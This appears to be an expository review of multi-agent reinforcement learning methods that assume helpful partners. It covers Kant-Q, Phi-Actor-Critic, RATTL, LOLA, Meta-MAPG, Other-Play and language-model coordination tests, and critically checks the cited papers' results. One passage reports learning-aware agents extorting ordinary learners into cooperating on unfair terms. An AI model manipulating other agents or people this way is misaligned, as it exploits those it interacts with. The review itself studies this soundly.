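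Let Qᵢ(s, ā) be agent i's value for the joint action in which every agent plays a. After a step in which all agents have played a, agent i sets

Qᵢ(s, ā) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, ā) + α [rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, ā′)],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ that all agents could take together. If the agents' actions differ, it changes nothing. An agent therefore needs to know only the state, its own reward and whether everyone acted alike. In the fishery, it stores eight values per state, compared with Friend-Q's 32,768.

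Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that this converges in symmetric games, where swapping the agents' roles swaps their payoffs. When all agents in such a game take the same action, they have the same expected reward, so each update is a sample from a single-agent problem in which one choice sets everyone's action. The other agents affect how often agent i updates its values, but not the values it is learning, so their learning doesn't make the problem non-stationary. If the agents keep trying every common action in every state, the usual guarantee for Q-learning applies and all their tables converge to the same values.

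The agents' behaviour also converges if one common action is best in each state. If several actions tie for best, small differences between their tables can make the agents miscoordinate indefinitely.

The result need not be a Nash equilibrium. At (C, C) in the prisoner's dilemma, each agent could still gain 2 by defecting, but Kant-Q never learns this because it discards every round in which the agents act differently. For the same reason, it misses outcomes that require different actions. In the Penalty game, Kant-Q compares only (A, A), (B, B) and (C, C), so it reaches a payoff of 2 instead of the 10 available at (A, C) and (C, A).

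### Exploring together

Kant-Q learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma even though each agent explored independently. Independent exploration failed in the fishery because five agents rarely try the same action by chance. Each agent explored half the time and chose among eight requests, so it explored any particular request with probability 0.5/8 = 1/16. If no agent currently favoured that request, all five tried it together about once in a million steps (1/16⁵). In the prisoner's dilemma, the two agents try the same action together once in 16 steps under the same condition.

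Bharadwaj and colleagues solve this with shared exploration. Before training, the agents agree on a seed for their random number generators, so they all draw the same random action at every step, and every step produces an update. Training episodes must also start from different stock levels, because agents that always act alike might otherwise never reach some levels. After training, the agents stop exploring and choose the action with the highest value.

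The table compares the methods in a setting with five agents over 12 months. "Team Q-learning" is independent Q-learning in which each agent learns from the group's average reward instead of its own.

| Method | Request from a full lake (tons) | Months survived | Catch per agent (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend-Q | 42.4 | 1.0 | 20 |
| Independent Q-learning | 48.4 | 1.0 | 20 |
| Team Q-learning, 10% exploration | 9.4 | 12.0 | 113 |
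| Kant-Q, independent exploration | 26.2 | 5.4 | 50 |
| Kant-Q, shared exploration | 10.0 | 12.0 | 120 |

With shared exploration, Kant-Q did equally well with 200 agents, while team Q-learning at the same exploration rate destroyed the lake in the first month. Even with five agents, team Q-learning divided the catch unevenly, because the average reward does not depend on who gets the fish. Kant-Q gives every agent the same catch by design. But its success in the fishery depends on an agreement made before training. This is easy to arrange among copies of one system but harder among agents from rival developers.

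Kant-Q also assumes that every other agent uses it. Suppose two agents have learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with γ = 0.9. Their values are 30 for common cooperation and 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28 for one round of common defection followed by cooperation. If a permanent defector now replaces one of them, the other never sees another round of common cooperation, so its value for common cooperation stays at 30. When it tries defecting, the update target is still 28. It therefore keeps cooperating and gets 0 per round, while the defector gets 5.

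An agent that starts with values near zero and meets only a defector would instead learn to defect, because common defection is the only entry it can update. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that Kant-Q does not detect or punish defectors.

### Companies that compete for bandwidth

Kant-Q cannot handle agents whose situations differ, such as the three companies in Tan and colleagues' study. The companies train image classifiers for tasks of varying difficulty on the same five user devices, share limited bandwidth and weight speed and energy use differently. Tan and colleagues say the prisoner's dilemma inspired their use of the conjecture. They argue that agents who trust each other not to deviate can reach a joint policy that is best for all, but the conjecture makes both agents defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

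Each company's reward rises with its classifier's accuracy and falls with delay and energy use. The competitive term mentioned earlier is

n q / (ε v + Σ nⱼ qⱼ),

where n is the number of devices the company uses, q is how finely it rounds the numbers they send, v is the amount of data sent and ε is a constant. The sum runs over its rivals. Each company would like its rivals to use fewer devices and coarser rounding, while each rival has a reason to do the opposite.

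Suppose all three companies use 3 devices and a q of 16. If εv is negligible, the term is 48/96 = 0.5. In one round, a company can change n by at most 1 and q by at most 4, so the most helpful move would be for each rival to drop to 2 devices and a q of 12. The term would then be 48/48 = 1, and any increase in the company's own n or q would raise it by twice as much. The conjecture could therefore lead all three companies to keep raising n or q in competition with each other.

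The results show no sign of a conflict between the companies. They sent 19.2 megabits per round in total, compared with 23.8 under MAPPO. All three also had higher average rewards than under MAPPO, so the higher total reward did not leave any of them worse off.

That lead (245.3 to 229.8) could easily be due to chance, as noted earlier. The three companies' average rewards also add up to 243.3, not 245.3, which reduces the lead from 15.5 to 13.5. The reported spreads for the totals are the sums of the companies' own spreads. If those are standard deviations, adding them is correct only if the three rewards are perfectly correlated, in which case the lead would be about 0.9 standard errors. If the rewards vary independently, it would be 1.5 standard errors, which is still weak evidence. The evidence could be stronger if one company tends to do well in runs where another does badly, but the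 published figures are not enough to tell whether this happens.

Even if the lead is reliable, the conjecture might not be its cause, because the two algorithms also differ in other ways, such as the use of stored experience. Tan and colleagues do not test a version of their algorithm that averages over rivals' actual behaviour instead of using the conjecture. They also do not show that the game meets the no-conflict condition, and their convergence theorem does not establish this either.

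The companies' interests may have conflicted only mildly. Accuracy, delay and energy use depend largely on a company's own choices, so optimism about rivals may have had little effect on how it ranked its options. Tan and colleagues tested removing each part of the reward in turn, and report that setting the weight of the competitive term to zero had little effect on the overall reward. But five of the 12 rewards in these tests match other algorithms' rewards in the main comparison to two decimal places. This may be a copying error, and it makes the tests hard to rely on. The main comparison suggests that the conjecture need not be harmful when companies compete, but it gives no reason to expect the same under stronger conflict.

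### High welfare with a limit on regret

An agent can also take the others' interests into account directly. Phi-Actor-Critic, an algorithm by Lee and colleagues, maximises the sum of all agents' returns while limiting how much each agent could gain by deviating. Its target is a correlated equilibrium, where no agent gains by ignoring its recommended action. Greenwald and Hall (2003) had already combined correlated equilibrium with Q-learning in *Correlated Q-Learning*.

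For each alternative action a′, the algorithm defines agent i's regret as

max[0, Qᵢ(s, a′, a₋ᵢ) − Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)].

This is the amount the agent would have gained by switching to a′ while the others did what they actually did. The conjecture, in contrast, changes the others' actions to suit the agent. Phi-Actor-Critic's critic estimates the regrets for all alternatives at once. The algorithm combines them into a single magnitude Mᵢ, the square root of the sum of their squares, averaged over experience, and tries to keep Mᵢ below 0.15. To enforce the limit, it subtracts a penalty from the objective, with a weight αᵢ that it updates by

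αᵢ ← max[0, αᵢ + η(Mᵢ − 0.15)],

where η is a step size. The penalty grows while regret is above the limit and shrinks when it is below. At the start of training, the algorithm turns the penalty off so that the agents can explore. The actor also favours actions that the agent has regretted not taking.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Lee and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate, whereas MAPPO's tended to defect. But mutual cooperation, (C, C), is not a correlated equilibrium of the one-round game, because each agent could gain 2 by defecting, far more than the regret limit of 0.15. Retaliation could remove this gain in repeated play, but Lee and colleagues do not test whether their agents retaliate. The agents may cooperate simply because they maximise the sum of the payoffs, which is 6 for (C, C), 5 if one agent defects and 2 if both do. QMIX also cooperated, even though it has no regret limit.

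Lee and colleagues report balanced play in chicken, while other methods often ended with one agent giving way. If both agents always swerved, each could gain 1 by driving on, so this outcome would also exceed the limit. In the best correlated equilibrium, the agents play (C, C), (C, D) and (D, C) with equal probability, and each receives 2.67 on average. They would need a common signal to do this, such as a pattern in their past actions.

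The strongest result under conflicting interests comes from Harvest, a game in which apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, so agents that pick too many can leave fewer for everyone. Over five runs, Phi-Actor-Critic's agents collected a mean total of 134.3 apples (standard deviation 3.5), compared with 116.6 (8.0) for MAPPO, a lead of about 4.6 standard errors. But MAPPO divided the apples more evenly, with a Gini coefficient of 0.18 compared with 0.26, where 0 means equal shares. On an index that multiplies the total by one minus the Gini coefficient, Phi-Actor-Critic scored 99.4 and MAPPO 95.5, a difference of only about 1.1 standard errors.

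The results are harder to interpret in a game of tag. Phi-Actor-Critic had a mean reward of 12.6 and MAPPO 227.7, although Phi-Actor-Critic is the one that explicitly maximises total return. Lee and colleagues emphasise the difference in regret between agents, which was 54 for their method and 2,192 for MAPPO, and regard a large difference as a sign that some agents win at others' expense. Phi-Actor-Critic may well have been fairer, but a smaller difference in regret is not evidence that it found an outcome with higher welfare.

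The regret limit had little measurable effect in this game. Without it, total regret rose from 482 to 510 and the reward fell from 12.6 to 10.9, but both rewards had standard deviations of about 7. Removing the actor's bonus for regretted actions raised total regret to 1,933 and made it vary widely between runs.

Lee and colleagues measure stability with the critic's regret estimates. If the critic underestimates the gain from defecting, the agents will look stable even though one of them could do better by changing its policy. A more reliable test would hold the other agents' policies fixed, train one agent against them from scratch and measure how much more reward it gets than with its original policy.

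## What happens while the other agents are still learning and exploring?

Even agents that share a goal don't choose the best joint actions at first. Their policies change as they learn, and they explore by trying actions that they don't currently rate highest. The conjecture ignores both the learning and the exploration. If a critic takes the joint action as input and maximises over the others' next actions, its target doesn't change when their policies do. But the agent then learns how well it would do if the others chose those maximising actions, which they may not do yet.

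An agent that estimates its partners' current policies avoids this bias, but its learning target again changes as the partners learn. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues group methods for handling changing partners into five categories: ignoring the change, forgetting old data, responding to a target model, learning a model, and reasoning about what the others believe. The conjecture fits best in the target-model category, because the agent decides in advance what kind of partner to respond to.

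*Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games* (2021) studies a method by Arslan and Yüksel in which all agents keep their policies constant for long phases, so that each faces an ordinary Markov decision process within a phase. The joint policy then converges to an equilibrium, though not necessarily a good one.

### How wrong is the conjectured value?

The Climbing game gives a sense of the size of the error. Suppose agent 2 prefers A but picks an action uniformly at random with probability ε. It then plays A with probability 1 − 2ε/3 and each other action with probability ε/3. Agent 1 earns

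11(1 − 2ε/3) − 30(ε/3) = 11 − 17.3ε

from A, and (6 + 5)ε/3 = 3.7ε from C.

| ε | A actually earns | C actually earns | Conjectured value of A | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 9.3 | 0.4 | 11 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 5.8 | 1.1 | 11 | 5.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 11 | 10.4 |
| 1 | −6.3 | 3.7 | 11 | 17.3 |

At ε = 0.3, the conjectured value of A is almost twice its expected value, but A is still the right choice. Above an ε of about 0.52, C is the better action for agent 1. An agent that averages over its partner's behaviour would switch to C, but the optimistic agent stays with A.

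With more partners, less exploration is enough to reverse the ranking. The chance that at least one of n agents explores in a round is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, a measure that *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) takes from Matignon and colleagues. With ε = 0.1, this chance is 19% for two agents and 65% for ten. In the three-agent Climbing game, C overtakes A for agent 1 once ε reaches about 0.29 for both partners.

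Exploration above these levels is normal early in training. In the two-agent Climbing game, Christianos and colleagues start with an exploration bonus of 20. Under the ideal policy for that bonus, agent 2 plays A only 39% of the time, so agent 1 earns −5.3 from A and 3.4 from C. A becomes the better action against agent 2's actual policy once the bonus falls to about 3.2. The bonus reaches its final value of 0.1 after 80% of training, so if it falls linearly and the policies keep up with it, it reaches 3.2 after about two thirds of training. Until then, agent 1 prefers A only because of the conjecture.

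The bias lowers agent 1's reward while its partners explore, and can make up for this only if they later stop. Suppose agent 1 can take a certain reward of 8 instead of playing the Climbing game. Under the conjecture, it chooses the game, which it values at 11. While agent 2 explores with ε = 0.3, agent 1 plays A and earns on average 2.2 less per round than the certain reward. Once agent 2 stops exploring, agent 1 earns 3 more per round. If agent 2 never stops, the loss is permanent, and the critic's value for the game does not fall to reflect it.

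### Can learning noise undo cooperation?

So far the partner has merely delayed cooperation. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, argue that learning noise can also destroy cooperation that agents have already found. They study a stag hunt with two agents and a single state. Hunting stag together pays r_c, hunting it alone pays r_s, and hunting hare pays r_h whatever the partner does. An agent that maximises its average reward hunts stag only if its partner does so with a probability of at least

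p\* = (r_h − r_s)/(r_c − r_s).

With their payoffs of 5, −5 and 2, this threshold is 0.7.

Near the threshold, an agent can't easily tell from its rewards which action is better. If the partner hunts stag 80% of the time, stag pays 3 on average, 1 more than hare, but with a standard deviation of 4. An agent would have to hunt stag about 64 times before its average advantage over hare equalled two standard errors. A few unlucky rounds can therefore make an agent hunt stag less often, which gives its partner a reason to do the same. Ganguly and colleagues call this the "Optimist's Hangover" and describe the collapse as exponential and irreversible.

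In their formula, however, the probability of hunting stag starts slightly above p\* and approaches p\* without ever crossing it, so the formula does not show a collapse. A simpler calculation supports a weaker version of the claim. If a partner would hunt stag 75% of the time without exploring, but acts uniformly at random in 20% of rounds, it actually hunts stag 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 70% of the time, which is exactly the threshold. Any more exploration would turn the average gradient towards hare. But a partner that would otherwise always hunt stag could act at random in up to 60% of rounds before hare became the better choice, so cooperation is much more fragile while agents are still establishing it than afterwards.

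Ganguly and colleagues also state that optimistic methods are good at finding cooperation but lose it when partners remain noisy. They cite hysteretic learning, lenient learning and Zhang and colleagues' risk-seeking method, but tested none of them. The statement is wrong for the full conjecture if the critic is accurate, because stag is then worth 5 and hare 2 however noisy the partner is. Hysteretic learning, which gives bad results less weight than good ones, also tolerates more noise than averaging. If bad results get a tenth of the weight, a hysteretic learner prefers stag as long as its partner hunts stag at least 19% of the time. The claim is more plausible for lenient learners, which end up averaging as their leniency runs out.

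### Why penalising risk makes cooperation harder

An obvious response to an unpredictable partner is caution. In robust learning, an agent often subtracts a penalty for risk from an action's average return. Ganguly and colleagues show that this backfires in the stag hunt. Hare has a certain payoff, so the penalty falls only on stag. If the penalty is β standard deviations, the agent is indifferent when the partner's probability q of hunting stag satisfies

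q − p\* = β√(q(1 − q)).

The right-hand side is positive, so the partner has to be more reliable than before. With p\* = 0.7, the threshold rises to 0.74 for β = 0.1 and to 0.94 for β = 1. Ganguly and colleagues' formula for the new threshold divides the increase by r_c − r_s. This division does not follow from their starting point, and it makes the increase about ten times too small in this game. They are right that the threshold rises, which is the counterpart to Zhang and colleagues' finding that risk-seeking helps agents coordinate.

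*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports a consistent result in a longer stag hunt. The most risk-averse agents settled on hare, with team returns near 20, while the least risk-averse settled on stag, with returns near 60. Perturbing the partner's behaviour then sharply reduced the stag hunters' returns but barely changed the hare hunters'. Caution made returns more stable but much lower, and the stag hunters would have to lose about two thirds of their return before they did worse than the hare hunters.

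### Scaling updates by the partner's unpredictability

Ganguly and colleagues propose to leave the returns alone and make the agent's updates more cautious instead. The agent keeps a moving average p̂ of how often its partner hunts stag. Whenever the agent itself has hunted stag, it multiplies the advantage by a trust factor,

τ = 1/(1 + β p̂(1 − p̂)).

The factor is 1 if the partner is completely predictable and lowest at p̂ = 0.5, where it equals 0.8 for β = 1. Updates after hunting hare stay at full size, because the partner does not affect the payoff for hare. The algorithm, called RATTL, also raises β when rewards fall.

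According to the paper's main theorem, the trust factor lowers the cooperation threshold by β p\*(1 − p\*)/(r_c − r_s). For the stag hunt with β = 1, the formula gives 0.68, but the paper lists 0.58. For another of the paper's three example games, the formula gives 0.55, but the paper lists 0.45.

There is a deeper problem with the baseline b, the reward level that the agent subtracts to obtain the advantage. If the agent hunts stag with probability p and stag earns Q on average, the average gradient on stag's logit is

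p(1 − p)[τ(Q − b) − (r_h − b)].

The algorithm uses the mean of past rewards as its baseline. If this mean is up to date, b = pQ + (1 − p)r_h, and the bracket simplifies to (Q − r_h)(p + τ(1 − p)). The second factor is always positive, so the gradient step makes stag more likely exactly when Q exceeds r_h, as it would without the trust factor. The agent learns a little more slowly, but the threshold stays at 0.7.

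The trust factor can help if the baseline lags behind. Suppose the agents have cooperated for a while, so b = 5, and the partner then drops to hunting stag 65% of the time. Stag now earns 1.5 and hare 2, so the ordinary gradient favours hare. With β = 1 and p̂ = 0.65, τ is 0.81 and the bracket is about +0.15, so the agent keeps moving towards stag. The effect reverses after a bad spell. If b = 0 and the partner has recovered to 72%, stag earns 2.2, but the trust factor makes the agent move towards hare. So at best, the method prolongs whatever the agents were doing before.

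Neither experiment involves two learning agents, so the experiments do not settle the question. In the main experiment, the learner trained for 3,000 episodes against an opponent that drew a new random strategy at every step and never learned. RATTL with β = 1 settled on stag and RATTL with β = −1 on hare, while PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, hunted stag about 63% of the time. When Ganguly and colleagues added further noise to the opponent's strategy, RATTL with β = 1 hunted stag more than 92% of the time, RATTL with β = −1 about 10% and PPO about 75%. By symmetry, such an opponent hunts stag half the time on average. With the payoffs above, stag then earns an average of 0 per round and hare earns 2, so an agent that "retained" cooperation would have earned less than one that gave up. Continuing to hunt stag would make sense only with a partner that could learn to reciprocate.

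In a further comparison in the appendix, agents that maximised average reward kept hunting stag more than 90% of the time with 40% partner noise, contrary to the paper's argument that such agents collapse. Agents with β = 1 and β = 2 fell to about 50%. The paper labels β = 1 risk-seeking in the main experiment and risk-averse in this one. The appendix may apply the penalty to returns, which would explain the reversal, but the labels make it hard to tell.

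### When exploration hurts and when it helps

Other experiments suggest that the damage from noise depends on how likely a partner must be to cooperate before cooperating is the best response. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) randomly flips the agents' chosen actions in a stag hunt where a lone stag hunter still receives 1. Cooperation declined gradually as the noise increased, whereas it collapsed sharply in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs explain the gradual decline well, because hunting stag is the best response in this game whenever the partner hunts stag with probability above 1/2. A partner that intends to hunt stag stays above that threshold as long as fewer than half its actions flip.

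Persistent noise may still favour hare in the long run. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) reports this for a family of simple learning rules with small random perturbations, as Garrido-Merchán did for log-linear learning. It happens because a stag hunter loses payoff whenever its partner deviates.

Exploration can also affect behaviour after it ends. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) trained 900 agents that shared a single Q-network and played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a grid. They then switched learning off and measured cooperation at the same low level of randomness in every run. Agents that had explored more during training cooperated less afterwards, and their Q-values for cooperating and defecting were closer together.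 Cooperation fell much less when the network also received the current level of exploration and the stage of training as inputs, which could in principle help agents distinguish a partner's exploratory moves from its chosen ones. The size of the effect may not carry over to a no-conflict game with separate critics, because these agents shared a network and played a game that rewards defection.

Exploration can also help agents cooperate. In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026), exploration weakened agents' preference for defection in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperation keeps the environment prosperous. This made cooperation more valuable if the agents cared enough about the future. Exploration disrupts whatever the agents are currently doing, which helps if they are stuck in a bad outcome.

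Exploration mostly helps an agent that uses the conjecture, because it supplies the joint actions that the critic has to learn from. The partners' random actions can still affect the agent's choices, because the longer targets used by Christianos and colleagues contain real rewards.

### Taking the partner's learning into account

An agent using the conjecture assumes its partner will be helpful, whereas a learning-aware agent predicts how its own behaviour will change what its partner learns. The best-known learning-aware method is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA; Foerster et al., 2018), in which the agent maximises the return it would get after its partner takes an ordinary gradient step.

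In the stag hunt from the beginning, where hunting together pays 4, let the agents hunt stag with probabilities p and q. Agent 1's expected payoff is 3pq + q − 2p + 2. The slope of agent 2's payoff with respect to q is 3p − 2, so after a step of size η, agent 2 hunts stag with probability q + η(3p − 2). Substituting this into agent 1's payoff and differentiating with respect to p gives

3q − 2 + η(18p − 3).

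The ordinary gradient is 3q − 2, which is −0.5 when both agents start at 1/2. With η = 0.1, the look-ahead adds 0.6, so agent 1 moves towards stag. Hunting stag more often gives its partner a reason to do the same. When both agents reason this way and start with the same probability of hunting stag, they reach the good equilibrium if that probability is above 0.48, compared with 0.67 under the ordinary gradient. If agent 1 knows that its partner does not learn, η is 0 and agent 1 plays a best response. A learning-aware agent therefore avoids the conjecture's bias, but it needs to know how its partner learns. However, when p is below 1/6, the added term is negative and pushes the agent towards hare.

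Meta-MAPG, which Shcherbinin and colleagues found to reach the better stag hunt equilibrium more often than the ordinary gradient, reasons in a similar way. It looks several updates ahead and adds two corrections to the policy gradient, one for the agent's own future learning and one for its partners'. To see which correction matters, the researchers ran each version from 100 starting points:

| Version | Stag hunt | Repeated prisoner's dilemma |
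|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning correction only | 27% | 8% |
| With partner-learning correction only | 42% | 32% |
| With both corrections | 42% | 37% |

The entries show the share of runs that ended in cooperation. All of the gain in the stag hunt, and most of it in the prisoner's dilemma, comes from the correction for the partner's learning. The stag hunt result is about 2.3 standard errors above the ordinary gradient's, and a finer grid of 441 starting points supports it. Meta-MAPG reached cooperation from 72 of these points where the ordinary gradient failed, and it never failed where the ordinary gradient succeeded. Larger ordinary gradient steps did not help, but a stronger correction raised the share of successful starting points to 62.8%.

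Shcherbinin and colleagues also prove that the correction enlarges the region from which learning is sure to reach a chosen equilibrium, provided that the correction points towards that equilibrium when learning is near it. They did not measure this condition directly, but the correction pointed largely towards joint cooperation across the stag hunt grid, which is consistent with the condition. Because the correction does not vanish at an equilibrium, it can also shift the point where learning stops. They therefore suggest turning it off once the agents are close. Doing so did not reduce success in the stag hunt, where 42.5% of runs succeeded, compared with 41.25% when the correction stayed on.

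The advantage did not appear with neural networks. In an *Overcooked* kitchen where neither cook can make soup alone, every version had a median return of zero over 25 runs. The partner-learning version had the highest mean, 4.77 compared with 3.10 for the ordinary method, but nearly all of that 4.77 came from a single run with a return of 117. The versions performed about equally in three other cooperative tasks, and they all ended in defection when neural networks played the prisoner's dilemma.

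LOLA requires access to the partner's parameters. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) contrasts it with a second family of methods, which learn from experience how an agent's actions affect its partner's updates. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) do this in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, using a policy whose memory spans many episodes while ordinary partners update between episodes. Their algorithm credits each action with rewards from later episodes as well as the current one. The partners learn from a batch of episodes played in parallel, so one action can affect what happens later in all of them, and the algorithm therefore counts later rewards from the whole batch.

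In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the conjecture leads to defection, these learning-aware agents extorted ordinary learners, steering them into cooperating on unfair terms. When two extortionists then trained against each other, they moved to cooperation. Groups that mixed ordinary and learning-aware agents also came to cooperate, but groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting. Meulemans and colleagues explain that agents in these uniform groups no longer see anyone learn from one episode to the next, so they have no evidence that cooperating now could change what a partner does later.

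## What happens with unfamiliar partners, and how can an agent check its conjecture?

Partners that are still learning may eventually cooperate, but others never will. Suppose an agent has used the conjecture to learn to hunt stag (action A), and then meets a partner that always plays B. The agent keeps playing A and earns 0 per round, although playing B would earn it 2.

The agent's critic may be accurate, since (A, A) does give a reward of 4. But as Christianos and colleagues note, the actor's loss does not account for miscoordination. Each round with this partner only confirms that (A, B) gives 0, which the critic already predicted. The partner's repeated choice of B is evidence about how it will act, but the update never uses it that way, so more data do not correct the agent's choice. Kant-Q has a similar weakness when it meets a defector.

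The longer targets don't help here because, although they put real rewards into the value of future rounds, in a repeated one-state game this lowers the values of A and B equally. The actor usually stops updating after training, so it can react to a new partner only if its policy has memory and it trained with varied partners.

### Partners with a different convention

A partner may also be willing to cooperate but have learned a different way to do so. In the Penalty game, one training run may settle on (A, C) and another on (C, A). If agent 1 from the first run then plays with agent 2 from the second, both choose A. When each run is equally likely to reach either solution, pairs of agents from separate runs average −45, the same as agents that break the tie at random. The conjecture should make it easier for agents from separate runs to coordinate in the stag hunt and the Climbing game,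 because each game has only one best joint action and every successful run ends there.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, study agents that train separately and must cooperate the first time they meet. In their example, two agents each choose one of ten levers and are rewarded only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents that trained together settled on one of the nine and earned 1, but they failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. Two agents that each pick one of the nine at random match with probability 1/9, so they earn 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, the only one that stands out. An agent using the conjecture would never choose it, because its reward is the lowest.

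Other-Play, the training method that Hu and colleagues propose, maximises

average over φ of G(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where φ is a random relabelling of states and actions that leaves the game unchanged. In the Penalty game, φ can swap A and C. An agent that plays A then meets C half the time and A half the time, for an average of −45, whereas two agents that play B earn 2. Other-Play therefore chooses the cautious action that optimism was supposed to overcome. For agents from separate runs this is the right choice whenever the penalty is larger than 6, since the average of 10 and −6 is 2. Other-Play needs to know the game's symmetries in advance.

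### Evidence from people and separate training runs

Researchers have mostly tested jointly trained agents rather than agents that explicitly maximise over their partners' actions. Jointly trained agents adapt to the partners they train with, so their failures with unfamiliar partners are only indirect evidence about the conjecture.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to testing the maximum itself. It used a simplified version of *Overcooked* with five kitchens, and one of its agents was a planner that worked out a near-optimal joint plan for both cooks, carried out its first step, and planned again after seeing what its partner had done. Replanning corrected for the partner's last move, but the planner still assumed that the next one would be optimal. In the two kitchens where planning was feasible, the planner's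 score dropped drastically when its partner was a model of a human player. Carroll and colleagues noticed that much of the drop seemed to come from the planner assuming that its partner would move optimally, while people move much more slowly.

Sixty people also played with one of three learned agents. The agent trained with a model of human play earned more reward than the jointly trained agents in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the other two. The differences were smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people worked out what the jointly trained agents were doing and adapted to them.

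Hanabi is a harder test. In this cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25, and three mistakes end the game with a score of 0. Hu and colleagues reported that, when playing with people, a jointly trained bot averaged 9.15 and one trained with Other-Play averaged 15.75. But Other-Play agents still scored lower with unfamiliar partners than with copies of themselves. According to *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), in three-player games they averaged 23.98 with copies of themselves, 17.36 with agents from other training runs, and 12.18 in teams with a bot that imitates people.

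Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, make the broadest comparison in Hanabi. They trained bots to imitate human play from about 148,000 games, then improved them with reinforcement learning while keeping them close to human play. Other researchers can test their agents with these bots but cannot train agents on them. The table gives agents' average scores when paired with these bots.

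| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | not tested |
| Best response to a model of human play | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Joint training | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the human conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Human-like bots with each other | 22.76 | 20.86 |

In off-belief learning, an agent interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, which makes it harder for agents to develop private conventions. The jointly trained agent scored less than half of what the human-like bots scored with each other. That agent came from a single run, so its exact score may be partly luck. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, played 100 games instead of 1,000.

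The largest recent study with people again uses *Overcooked*. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained several pairs of agents in randomly generated kitchens and saved copies from early, middle and late in training. They trained a new agent with these copies as partners and had it predict the next state, which depends partly on what the partner does. In two kitchens new to the agent, 73 participants earned more with it than with any of five other agents. They also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating.

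In a simpler game, two agents earned a reward only if they reached the same one of two goals and stayed there. Zhang and colleagues found that an agent trained on many layouts, but only with itself, did well with new goal positions and much less well with new partners. When both were new, it earned about half as much as the agent trained with varied partners. Varied environments were therefore not enough to prevent arbitrary conventions. The two goals resemble the two solutions of the Penalty game, so an agent that uses the conjecture would probably have the same difficulty.

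Joint training doesn't always fail with unfamiliar partners. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) reports that agents trained with independent PPO generalised to new teammates in one benchmark about as well as agents trained with a rotating set of partners. This may happen when a game has only one sensible way to cooperate, or when failing to coordinate reduces the reward only slightly.

### Language models as partners

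Language models can play with unfamiliar partners without any joint training, because each can work out a strategy from a written description of the game. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested them in nine small games. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10, and a wrong one earns −10. Alice can let Bob see the animal, but this deducts 5 from the reward, leaving the pair with 5. She can also switch a light on or off with no deduction, but the two have never agreed on what the light means.

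Under the conjecture, the light is worth 10 because the most helpful Bob would read it correctly. If Bob guesses correctly with probability q, the light's expected value is 20q − 10, which exceeds 5 only if q is above 0.75. Without a shared convention, q is about one half, so the expected value is about 0.

Pairs of different models scored well below the safe payoff of 5 on average. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that any convention would be arbitrary but still used "on" to signal cat, while GPT-5.2 took "on" to mean dog. Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy made results worse. GPT-5.2 went from paying to reveal the animal about 75% of the time to about 5%, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. More capable models did not reliably do better. Two smaller models played the safe strategy almost perfectly, while the newer GPT-5.6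 Sol revealed the animal far less often than GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 made the safe choice more often when they reasoned more.

A shared written instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led the models to choose the safe 5 consistently. It also reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But it made the models too cautious in games where partners could have developed a convention as they played. Hayler and colleagues regard this excess caution as the lesser problem.

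In Hanabi, mixed teams of language models have done better. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) combined one Grok 3 Mini agent with o4-mini agents. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9, teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that language models may share conventions from their training data that separately trained game-playing agents lack.

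### Three checks on the conjecture

An agent that can see its partner's actions can compare them with the ones it conjectured. In the stag hunt, playing A is worthwhile if the partner plays A at least two thirds of the time. A partner that plays A exactly that often would play B three times in a row with probability (1/3)³, or about 4%. Seeing B three times in a row is therefore fairly strong evidence against the conjecture, and an agent that plays A in those rounds earns only 3 × 2 = 6 less than if it had played B.

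A simple count of mismatches can mislead in larger games, where several replies may be almost equally helpful. A better measure is the value lost because the partner did something else:

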